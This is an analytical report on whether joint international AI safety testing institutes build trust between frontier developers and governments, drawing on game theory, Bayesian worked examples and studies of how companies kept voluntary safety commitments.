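# Whether joint international AI safety testing bodies build trust between developers and states

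## What joint AI testing bodies are and what trust means here

Since November 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test advanced AI models. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network of such bodies, whose members have run joint tests since 2024.

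Supporters of joint testing say it does more than improve measurement. They argue that shared results build trust among governments, and between governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), in a way that declarations and voluntary commitments with no built-in check cannot. This claim is hard to assess because no published study appears to measure such trust directly, so anyone judging it has to infer trust from what governments and companies do.

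### What the institutes test

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, with a stated method of scoring. The AI Safety Institute (2024) listed four kinds when it first described its approach. Automated assessments ask a model a fixed set of questions, which gives broad but shallow coverage. In red-teaming, experts probe the model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. Uplift studies compare what a person could do with the model to what the same person could do with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and a task with many steps, and observe what it does.

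In one early example, the institute used a set of 101 microbiology questions to compare models from 2021 to 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Those models are long obsolete, but the method is appealing because giving models the same questions produces scores that anyone can compare. It is much harder to say what those scores mean for safety. In a cyber-attack study from the same period, the institute's partners relied on expert judgement and had no baseline of people working without a model.

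Results also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and tuning a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the tester did too little elicitation.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. It leaves the developer time to repair a safeguard or delay the launch, and it can give the tester a version that the public never sees. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, and that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or absent safeguards. These versions are useful because when a public model refuses a question about toxins, the tester learns little about how much information it could provide.

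### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains why ministers set up the institute. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders were "unable to verify the results". The government therefore had no way of knowing whether to trust a company's safety report, even if it was accurate. Companies also had no common standard of quality, and some tests require secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold.

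Ministers gave the AI Safety Institute no authority over anyone. It is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not certify any system as safe, and it called its work a "secondary check". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found the same pattern in the British, American and Japanese institutes, which are technical government bodies with a safety mandate and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office is the exception, since it also regulates under the AI Act.

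The American body has changed most. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as more or less the same. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This report calls it CAISI to avoid confusion, because it signed its current agreements with developers under that name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include testing models for national-security risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so allies who read its test results are reading the work of a body that also represents American commercial interests.

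The U.S. body is also small. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, although the United States has most of the leading developers.

### The Network

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a non-binding statement of intent on AI safety science. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) expresses a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The signatories wrote that their cooperation "may include" exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models, where appropriate.

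The network first convened in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but were not among the initial members, while Kenya joined without having signed, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

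In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). They dropped the word "safety" after calls led by the UK. The head of South Korea's institute explained the change as a realignment of priorities with a fast-moving technology (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance on how to run evaluations. One aim was to make results from different evaluators easier to compare (AI Security Institute, 2026, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*).

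The Network is a group of national bodies that sometimes carry out a joint testing exercise, a test that several of them plan, run and analyse together. This is a more modest arrangement than the phrase "joint testing body" suggests. The Seoul statement gives the Network no power to demand a model from a company, enter a laboratory or overrule a member. It relies on its members and the developers who cooperate with them for access to models, except for those that anyone can download.

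China is not a member. The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* records that China signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust here means a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party because one expects it to act as agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats as basic the distinction between this attitude and trustworthiness, the property of deserving trust. Either can exist without the other. For example, a government may trust a developer that is quietly withholding its most dangerous model, and distrust one that has disclosed everything.

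"Testing builds trust" could mean at least two things. Testing could make companies and governments behave better, or it could change what others believe about them. Changing beliefs is worthwhile only if the new beliefs match how those companies and governments behave, so a testing programme that made everyone more trusting whatever the results showed would be a bad one.

Trust is also narrower than reliance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that collapses under a vase. The owner has reason to be annoyed but not to feel betrayed. On one account in the same article, firms and government bodies have wills in a loose enough sense that people can trust them, and so can be betrayed by them. But most of the philosophical writing concerns individual people, and some of it makes trust depend on goodwill,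 which it would be strange to look for between a ministry and a software company. The definition above requires only an expectation and a willingness to act on it, which puts it close to what philosophers call risk-assessment views. Critics usually object that these views blur the line between trust and reliance. The objection has some force here, because a government that uses a developer's figures for lack of any others is relying on the company even if it doesn't trust it.

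The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, past a certain threshold, the more one party monitors and constrains another, the less it trusts that party. Testing is a form of monitoring. If UK AISI checked every claim a developer made, it would not need to trust the developer about any of them, and a critic could fairly conclude that testing replaces trust.

Trust usually has three parts: the party that trusts, the party it trusts, and what it trusts that party to do.

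[Drafting slip in the sentence above. It should read: "The way out is that trust usually has three parts: one party trusts another to do some particular thing."]

A test can remove the need for trust on one point and create it on another. A tester who measures a model's hacking ability no longer has to take the developer's word for it, but does have to trust that the developer will release the same model. A developer that gives testers a model without safeguards is also vulnerable to leaks, and a government that acts on another government's test results is vulnerable to that government's mistakes.

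### Who has to trust whom

A state and a developer have to trust each other. The state needs the developer to supply the real model in good time and act on what the testers find, and the developer needs the state to test competently and keep the developer's secrets.

Between allied states, the issue is whether one will use another's work. If not, CSIS analysts warned, firms might have to prove a product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions. The analysts were arguing about cost, but common methods avoid a repeated test only if the second country believes the first country's results. That belief depends on more than laboratory technique. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had recently become an informal reporting line for CAISI officials, and some critics feared that findings could be altered or muted.

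Rival states can test each other's models without cooperating. The US body CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nobody in China had to agree to the test, because Z.ai had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it run. The United States learned something about the model, but the assessment is not evidence that either side trusts the other.

Finally, developers have to form expectations about one another. A company that delays a launch to fix a flaw would like to know that its competitors would do the same. Competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what developers can share directly, and in 2023 the UK government suggested that its institute might serve as a "trusted intermediary". *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that when AI companies signed voluntary guidelines in autumn 2026, President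 Trump said, "They're really going to be policing each other."

### Five signs of trust

Five kinds of behaviour give outsiders something to observe. Each can have causes other than trust.

1. How deep the access is. A tester may get only what paying customers get, or a model without its safeguards. Deeper access leaves the developer more exposed, so a developer that grants it freely probably expects the tester to behave well.

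2. How early it comes. Under a US order of 2 June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The arrangement is voluntary. A bill introduced that November would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If it passed, early access would show that companies obey the law and would reveal much less about trust.

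3. Whether the tester publishes adverse findings. A developer that keeps cooperating after an unflattering report has accepted a real cost. Silence is harder to read. UK AISI said from the start that it would publish only a selection of results, partly for security reasons, and CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

4. Whether one party accepts another's result instead of repeating the test. Between states this is probably the most telling sign, because the accepting government gives up its own check. It may also simply lack the staff to run one. Secrecy makes acceptance harder to justify: UK AISI kept its methods confidential in 2024 so that nobody could game them. By February 2026 Network members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and in principle repeatable, but the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still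 listed what to share as an open question.

5. Whether cooperation survives a dispute. Working together costs little while nothing goes wrong. A blocked request or a botched test gives each side a reason to leave, and staying then means more, unless the party that stays had nowhere else to go.

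## Why a test result can persuade where a promise does not

A government can judge whether a developer is careful by the developer's promises or by how its model performs in an outside test. Game theory, the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, gives good reasons to put more weight on the test. It also shows that promises are sometimes believable, and that a badly run test is hardly better evidence than a promise.

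### What talk can achieve

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked by the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still be informative. In their example, an employer has to place an applicant in either a demanding job, which suits an able person, or an easier job, which suits a less able one. If the applicant wants whichever job suits her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, so the employer can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

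Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. The promise "We test our models thoroughly before release" is not self-signalling, because a careless developer would like a government to believe it just as much as a careful one would.

The two sides' interests usually overlap without matching. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when a sender knows more than the receiver about something measured on a scale, such as ability or risk, in equilibrium the sender divides the scale into bands and reports only the band. Farrell and Rabin explain why with the example of a job applicant who would like to seem slightly more able than she is. If the employer believed exact claims, she would exaggerate slightly. The employer would learn to discount her claims, she would exaggerate more,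 and exact claims would lose their meaning. Broad claims can survive because claiming the next band up would put her in a job she couldn't do. The bands become broader as the two sides' interests move further apart. Full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024).

By this reasoning, a government may learn something when a company calls its model "low risk", since few companies would want officials to ignore a model dangerous enough to ruin the company. But the government would be unwise to rely on the company's word that the risk is 2% rather than 3%.

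Promises about future conduct face a further problem. Farrell and Rabin ask whether the speaker, once believed, would still want to keep the promise. In their example, two hunters can each hunt a stag or rabbits. If both hunt the stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8. A hunter who promised to hunt the stag and expected the other to join him would keep his promise, since 9 is better than 8. But even a hunter who planned to catch rabbits would want the other to believe that promise, because he would then get 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk does nothing in this game. Farrell and Rabin find his argument forceful but still suspect that talk would help a good deal.

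Developers who promise each other to slow down are in much the same position as two firms that Farrell and Rabin discuss, one of which tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." Each firm gains if its rival cuts back, whatever it plans to do itself, so the offer proves little. Yet antitrust law discourages firms from talking this way about prices because such talk is suspected of working, and Farrell and Rabin note that experiments generally support this suspicion. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts.

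A statement alone can become credible when it leads other people to spend money. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* models two leaders whose announcements lead businesses to prepare for international cooperation. A leader who doesn't intend to cooperate is unwilling to make those businesses pay for useless preparations, so an announcement is some evidence of the leader's intentions, although market imperfections can make that evidence less clear. A declaration on AI might gain credibility this way, but only if it led firms to spend money, for example on hiring auditors and redesigning products.

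### Costly signals and the trust game

The alternative to talk is a costly signal, an act that would be harder or more expensive for an untrustworthy party than for a trustworthy one. *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd, 2005) applies the idea to states that fear each other. Kydd treats trust as one side's estimate of the probability that the other would return cooperation instead of exploiting it. In his game, a state is willing to make itself vulnerable when that estimate is high enough, given the payoffs, to make the risk worth taking.

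Each player can cooperate or hold back. A trustworthy player gets:

- 3 if both cooperate
- 2 if it holds back while the other cooperates
- 1 if both hold back
- 0 if it cooperates alone

An untrustworthy player gets a payoff of 3 for exploiting the other player and only 2 for mutual cooperation, so it does better by not cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Let p be the probability that the other player is trustworthy, and suppose that trustworthy players cooperate. Cooperating is worth 3p on average, and holding back is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when p is above 0.5. Two trustworthy players who each start with p below 0.5 will both hold back, although both would be better off if they both cooperated.

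Kydd's solution is to play an earlier round for smaller stakes. If the stakes are tiny, an untrustworthy player will cooperate too, in order to set up a more profitable betrayal later, so cooperation is weak evidence of trustworthiness. If they are very high, even a trustworthy player will not take the risk. At intermediate stakes, trustworthy players cooperate and untrustworthy ones prefer to take what they can get at once. Kydd (2000) writes in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that this requires trustworthy players to be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd concludes that even states with very little trust can reassure each other, provided they really are trustworthy, but also argues that most of the mistrust in the Cold War was justified.

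Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this model in a laboratory with 321 people, almost all undergraduates. The players played for small sums in the same proportions as the payoffs above. Yoder and Haynes told each player that the other had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being trustworthy, and varied the first-round stakes from a fifth to twice those of the second round. Trustworthy players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round when its stakes were lowest, and nearly 85% when they were highest. Players also raised their opinion of a partner more when cooperation had put more at risk.

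But the effects were weaker than Kydd's theory implies. Among pairs of trustworthy players, second-round cooperation peaked at just over 40%, or 54% among those who started with high trust. When initial trust was low, such pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at moderate stakes. Some players were too pessimistic about their partners. Those who held back when cooperating would have given them a higher payoff guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that experienced officials might behave more rationally than students. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect that costly signals help least when initial trust is low, which is also when governments would most like them to work.

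### A worked illustration

The figures below are invented to show the reasoning. A government is deciding whether to cooperate with a developer by sharing secret information about threats and relying on the developer to fix the problems testers find. The government thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the developer is careful. With the payoffs above, it needs a probability of 0.5 to cooperate, so it holds back for now.

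Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence. Suppose that 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones would pass a certain test. The probability that a developer is careful, once it has passed, is

(0.4 × 0.90) ÷ (0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30) = 0.36 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

The same calculation works for any evidence, and in each row below the government starts from 0.40.

| What the government sees | Share of careful developers | Share of careless developers | New belief that the developer is careful |
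|---|---|---|---|
| Developer signs a declaration | 99% | 95% | 0.41 |
| Developer declines to sign | 1% | 5% | 0.12 |
| One pass | 90% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Two independent passes | 81% | 9% | 0.86 |
| One failure | 10% | 70% | 0.09 |
| A pass, chosen as the best of three results | 99.9% | 65.7% | 0.50 |
| A pass on a weak test | 90% | 80% | 0.43 |

Signing the declaration barely changes the government's view of a developer, because almost every developer signs. Declining would be quite informative, but few decline. A single passed test, however, is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. The test result is more persuasive because of how much more often careful developers pass than careless ones, not because of how solemn or technical the evidence looks.

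Testing raises trust in some developers and lowers it in others. Of every 100 developers like this one, 54 would pass and 46 would fail. The government's trust would rise to 0.67 for those that passed and fall to 0.09 for those that failed, so its average would stay at 0.40. By distinguishing between developers, a fair test helps cooperation when the government starts out too wary to cooperate with any of them. A government that started at 0.6 would already be cooperating with them all, and testing could only lead it to stop cooperating with some.

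The best-of-three row shows how selective reporting weakens the evidence. A careless developer has only a 30% chance of passing one test, but about a 66% chance of passing at least one in three. If it can report just its best result, a government that knows this should raise its confidence that the developer is careful only to about 0.50, which is the threshold. The best of three results is then weaker evidence than a single test reported honestly. The remedy is for the tester to control which results are released, or at least to disclose how many tests it ran. UK AISI's policy of publishing only some of its results creates a related problem for outsiders, even when the reason is security.

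Weak elicitation does similar damage because careless developers then pass almost as often as careful ones. In the table's last row, passing such a test is only slightly better evidence of care than signing a promise.

The figure of 0.86 also depends on the second test being independent of the first. If a second institute uses the same questions and tools, a developer that wrongly passed the first test will probably pass the second, and the belief should stay near 0.67. So a joint testing exercise in which every member follows one method may reveal less about a developer than several separate tests would, though it can still reveal a good deal about the testers.

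A more basic objection is that a test measures a model, while trust concerns the people who built it. A high score for hacking ability may be no evidence of whether a company is honest. The calculation works only if careful conduct affects the result, as it might in a test of whether safeguards hold or whether the company repaired a flaw that testers found last time. The calculation also assumes that the government reasons correctly about the developer, but *Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* cites earlier research in which people deciding whether to trust focused on what they themselves stood to gain or lose and neglected the other side's incentives.

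Agreeing to a test can signal that a developer is careful before any result arrives, provided that failing would harm the developer. With the pass rates above, a careful developer gains by volunteering unless the loss from failing is more than nine times the gain from passing. For a careless developer, the limit is less than half the gain. Between those limits, only careful developers volunteer. If the tester keeps every failure secret and nobody acts on it, failing does almost no harm, so careless developers volunteer too and the government learns nothing from a developer's willingness to be tested.

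### Why bad news can help the tester

An adverse result should lower trust in the developer, as it does in the illustration, but it may raise trust in the tester.

Suppose an allied government thinks the testing institute is equally likely to be honest or to pass everyone for political or commercial reasons. A pass now raises the ally's belief in the developer only from 0.40 to about 0.49, just short of the threshold, because a dishonest institute would have passed the developer anyway. The pass also lowers the ally's belief that the institute is honest from 0.50 to about 0.35. But if the institute reports a failure, the ally knows that it does not pass everyone. After that, a pass for a similar developer raises the ally's belief in that developer to the full 0.67.

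The honesty of real institutes is harder to judge, because a captured institute might fail small companies or foreign rivals while protecting the largest firms at home. An unfavourable finding is therefore the strongest evidence of a tester's honesty when it goes against the interests of the tester or its government.

### Institutions as suppliers of information

Governments could run tests as the need arose instead of building a standing body. *After Hegemony* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Keohane, offers a general reason to build one. Its argument starts from George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer less than a good car is worth, and owners of good cars may decide not to sell. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make these sales possible. Similarly, a government that cannot tell careful developers from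 careless ones treats them all as average, and a careful company gains nothing by being careful.

Keohane then turns to a theorem by the economist Ronald Coase. If a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing, the two can strike a bargain that leaves both better off, without a government ordering it. But Coase assumed clear legal liability, perfect information and no cost of bargaining, and Keohane points out that world politics meets none of these conditions. International institutions are useful so far as they make up for this, by giving governments more equal information and making agreements easier to reach and more damaging to break. Keohane thinks it is a mistake to see them as failed attempts at world government. His account fits the Network, which has no power to give orders.

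Keohane (1982) argues in *The demand for international regimes* that a standing arrangement is worthwhile when many connected issues come up together. If the issues were few or unconnected, governments could settle each one separately. AI testing seems to fit this argument. What a tester may see, how it keeps secrets and what it publishes all affect one another, and once members have agreed on rules, they need not renegotiate them for every model.

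An institution can also pass on part of what it knows. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can ask each side for its private information and promise to reveal only some of it, depending on what the other side has said. Companies talking directly may be unable to do this. A testing institute might tell a developer that its rivals had met a certain standard without disclosing how.

Keohane argues that self-interested governments cooperate, even if they don't like each other, because they can watch one another and expect to deal with each other again. He also warns that arrangements that benefit their members can harm outsiders, and that some exist to do so.

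### Whether contact matters more than results

On a rival account, trust comes from experts working together, and the score a model gets hardly matters. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, in their review of theories of international institutions, distinguish explanations based on interests, power and knowledge. Keohane's is based on interests. The knowledge-based school includes work on epistemic communities, which are groups of experts in different countries who share methods and ideas of good evidence and whose advice governments follow. On this view, British and Japanese evaluators who spend months arguing about how to score a model come to trust one another's judgement, and their ministries come to share some of that trust.

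Functionalists, who studied European integration among other things, expected cooperation on technical tasks to spread into more political ones, which they called spillover. Keohane's explanation is based more on self-interest. He argues that members have more favours to trade when they expect an arrangement to grow.

*The Puzzle of Trust in IR*, a London School of Economics thesis, argues that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe fosters a "propensity to trust" through confidence-building activities and continuing dialogue, so that members increasingly try to give each other the benefit of the doubt. But Russia later invaded Ukraine, in 2022, when both countries were members. Such contact may well build trust between the people who take part, but ministers who have never met them can still decide not to cooperate.

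Familiarity may also make evaluators slower to question colleagues they have come to like, so trust could rise even though those colleagues are no more trustworthy. Trust based on test results can at least fall when the results warrant it.

### Whether checking leaves any trust to build

The objection that testing replaces trust can be stated in terms of behaviour. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), a study of simulated agents that can pay to monitor one another, measures trust as reduced monitoring. By that measure, a government that keeps cooperating with a developer but demands a full test of each new model shows very little trust in the developer.

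The illustration suggests how checking could nevertheless lead to trust. After two independent passes, the government's belief is 0.86, and a failure would lower it to 0.46, so another test could still change what the government does. After three passes, the belief is about 0.95, and a single failure would lower it only to 0.72, which is high enough to cooperate. One more test could not then change the decision by itself, so a sensible government would stop paying for routine tests and trust the company's record instead.

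That calculation holds only if careful developers stay careful and old results still apply. Both conditions are doubtful in AI. Companies replace their models within months, and a company that was careful last year may become less careful when a competitor gets ahead. If old evidence becomes outdated as fast as new evidence arrives, the government can never test less. Testing would then support cooperation indefinitely but build little trust.

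### Which came first

Countries that test models together may well trust each other more than countries that don't, but that would not prove that testing built the trust. Parties that already trust each other find it easier to share secrets and set up joint bodies. Several of the Network's members were military allies of the United States long before any of them had an AI institute. Keohane's theory adds to the doubt because it explains institutions by the benefits governments expect from them, and governments probably expect more from a joint body when they already think well of its other members.

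Yoder and Haynes avoided this difficulty by assigning initial trust at random. Their results also suggest that reverse causation is a real possibility, because trustworthy players took the first step less often when initial trust was lower. Nobody can assign trust to governments at random, so evidence has to come from situations where the explanations imply different outcomes.

| Explanation | After a bad result | As good results accumulate | Where it should show most clearly |
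|---|---|---|---|
| Results change beliefs | Trust in the developer falls, and trust in the tester may rise | Governments repeat fewer tests | Parties that began wary, given a demanding test |
| Contact builds trust | Little changes while the experts keep meeting | Trust grows with time spent together, whatever the scores | Teams that keep the same staff |
| Checking replaces trust | Cooperation shrinks on the point that failed | Governments test as much as before | Cooperation that ends when access ends |
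| Earlier trust creates joint bodies | Friendly parties explain the result away | Trust stays about where it started | Alliances that are older than the testing |

Timing can help separate these explanations. If two governments accepted each other's results from the first day, their earlier relationship is more likely the reason. If they began by repeating every test and stopped after a run of matching results, the results probably explain more of their trust, although their staff will also have got to know each other by then. A law requiring wary parties to test together would help a researcher because the parties could not choose whether to join, but their cooperation would then be weak evidence of trust.

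A dispute over another issue, such as trade, can also help show why governments accept each other's test results. If two governments still accept them after falling out, their earlier goodwill explains this less well. Keohane argued that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Habit or the cost of building a replacement institution might explain the continued acceptance, and an observer would have to check whether either government had quietly started repeating the tests itself.

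## What declarations and voluntary commitments have achieved

Careful and careless developers both sign declarations, so signing shows little about how careful a company is. Its later conduct can show more, and since 2023 several groups of researchers have compared developers' conduct with their promises. The leading companies can point to public evidence that they have done much of what they promised. But outsiders can hardly check the most demanding promises, and several companies have since weakened them.

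### What the signatories promised

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 29 governments, including China's, signed a declaration that set an agenda for building a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. Each government would also develop its own policies, along with evaluation metrics, safety testing tools and more openness from developers. Outsiders could see whether a government had set up a testing body, but the declaration gave no way to judge whether that body was any good.

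The White House commitments were more specific. Seven companies signed them in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous behaviour, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, research societal risks, and help with problems such as climate change and cancer. The only promise that required them to publish anything was to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

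In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it would measure severe risks, the threshold at which it would find them intolerable and how it would stay below that threshold. According to the law firm Freshfields, the details of these thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its threshold.

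Anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time. The promise to stop if models reach a set threshold is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold and may be the only one that knows how close its models have come to it.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the wording of the eight commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only where it found evidence that the company had done what it promised.

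The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Without the four questions on marking, the overall average falls to about 47%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

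Companies did worst on guarding model weights. Their average score is either 17% or 23%, because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another.

These scores do not measure how much the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business better. Every company, for example, reported its models' capabilities, which it had commercial reasons to do anyway.

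### What the Seoul commitments produced

Twelve of the 20 Seoul signatories have published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Researchers disagree about how many of the other eight broke their promise to publish one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

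The deadline probably did some good. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks at the time of the Seoul meeting, but companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Many were late or incomplete. In February 2025 the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 original signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, had seven experts grade nine companies.

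The frameworks commit companies to rather little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

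Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House commitments: questions with public evidence | Seoul framework: strength of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The companies rank in much the same order in both columns, but the percentages measure different things. A company scores well in the first column by doing something and publishing evidence of it. It can still score badly in the second if it leaves itself free to stop.

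Several companies have used that freedom. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and set specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber-attack ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds and the commitment to outside testing. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed the figure and the dates.

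In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if its competitors continued, and explained its reasons at length. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions of Anthropic's policy. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause.

If a company can move its threshold, or waive it when competitors carry on, it can keep the Seoul promise and still do what it would have done without one. A government reading such a framework can't predict what the company will do when a threshold is reached. Some of this flexibility is defensible, because a company that stopped alone might only give the lead to a less careful rival, and a company that learns more about a risk should be able to revise its threshold.

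### Broken promises and missing evidence

A low score can mean a company broke a commitment, or kept it without publishing proof. Wang and colleagues could not tell which for most of the White House commitments. A company may guard its model weights very well and have good reasons not to describe how. It may also have given a government information that it is not free to disclose.

At Seoul, by contrast, developers promised to publish their frameworks, so Mistral's failure to publish one is a breach whatever precautions it takes in private. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model's tests and limits, even though it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

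Researchers who work from documents can also be too generous, giving high marks to a company that writes detailed promises and then ignores them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true because it cannot verify them.

By running a model, an outside tester could find out whether its safeguards hold, whether the images it generates carry a watermark and whether the developer has described its abilities accurately. But someone would have to inspect the company itself to learn who can copy the weights, or whether the company looks for spies among its staff.

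The results would also have to be made public, but in late 2025 none of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN. Its signatories want mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. As Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports, they also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

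The Call is not binding, specifies no thresholds and creates no agency. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 leaders who had endorsed it. They included leaders from at least five of the Network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore. The list did not include Britain, France, or the two countries with the most authority over the leading developers, the United States and China. A day after the launch, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

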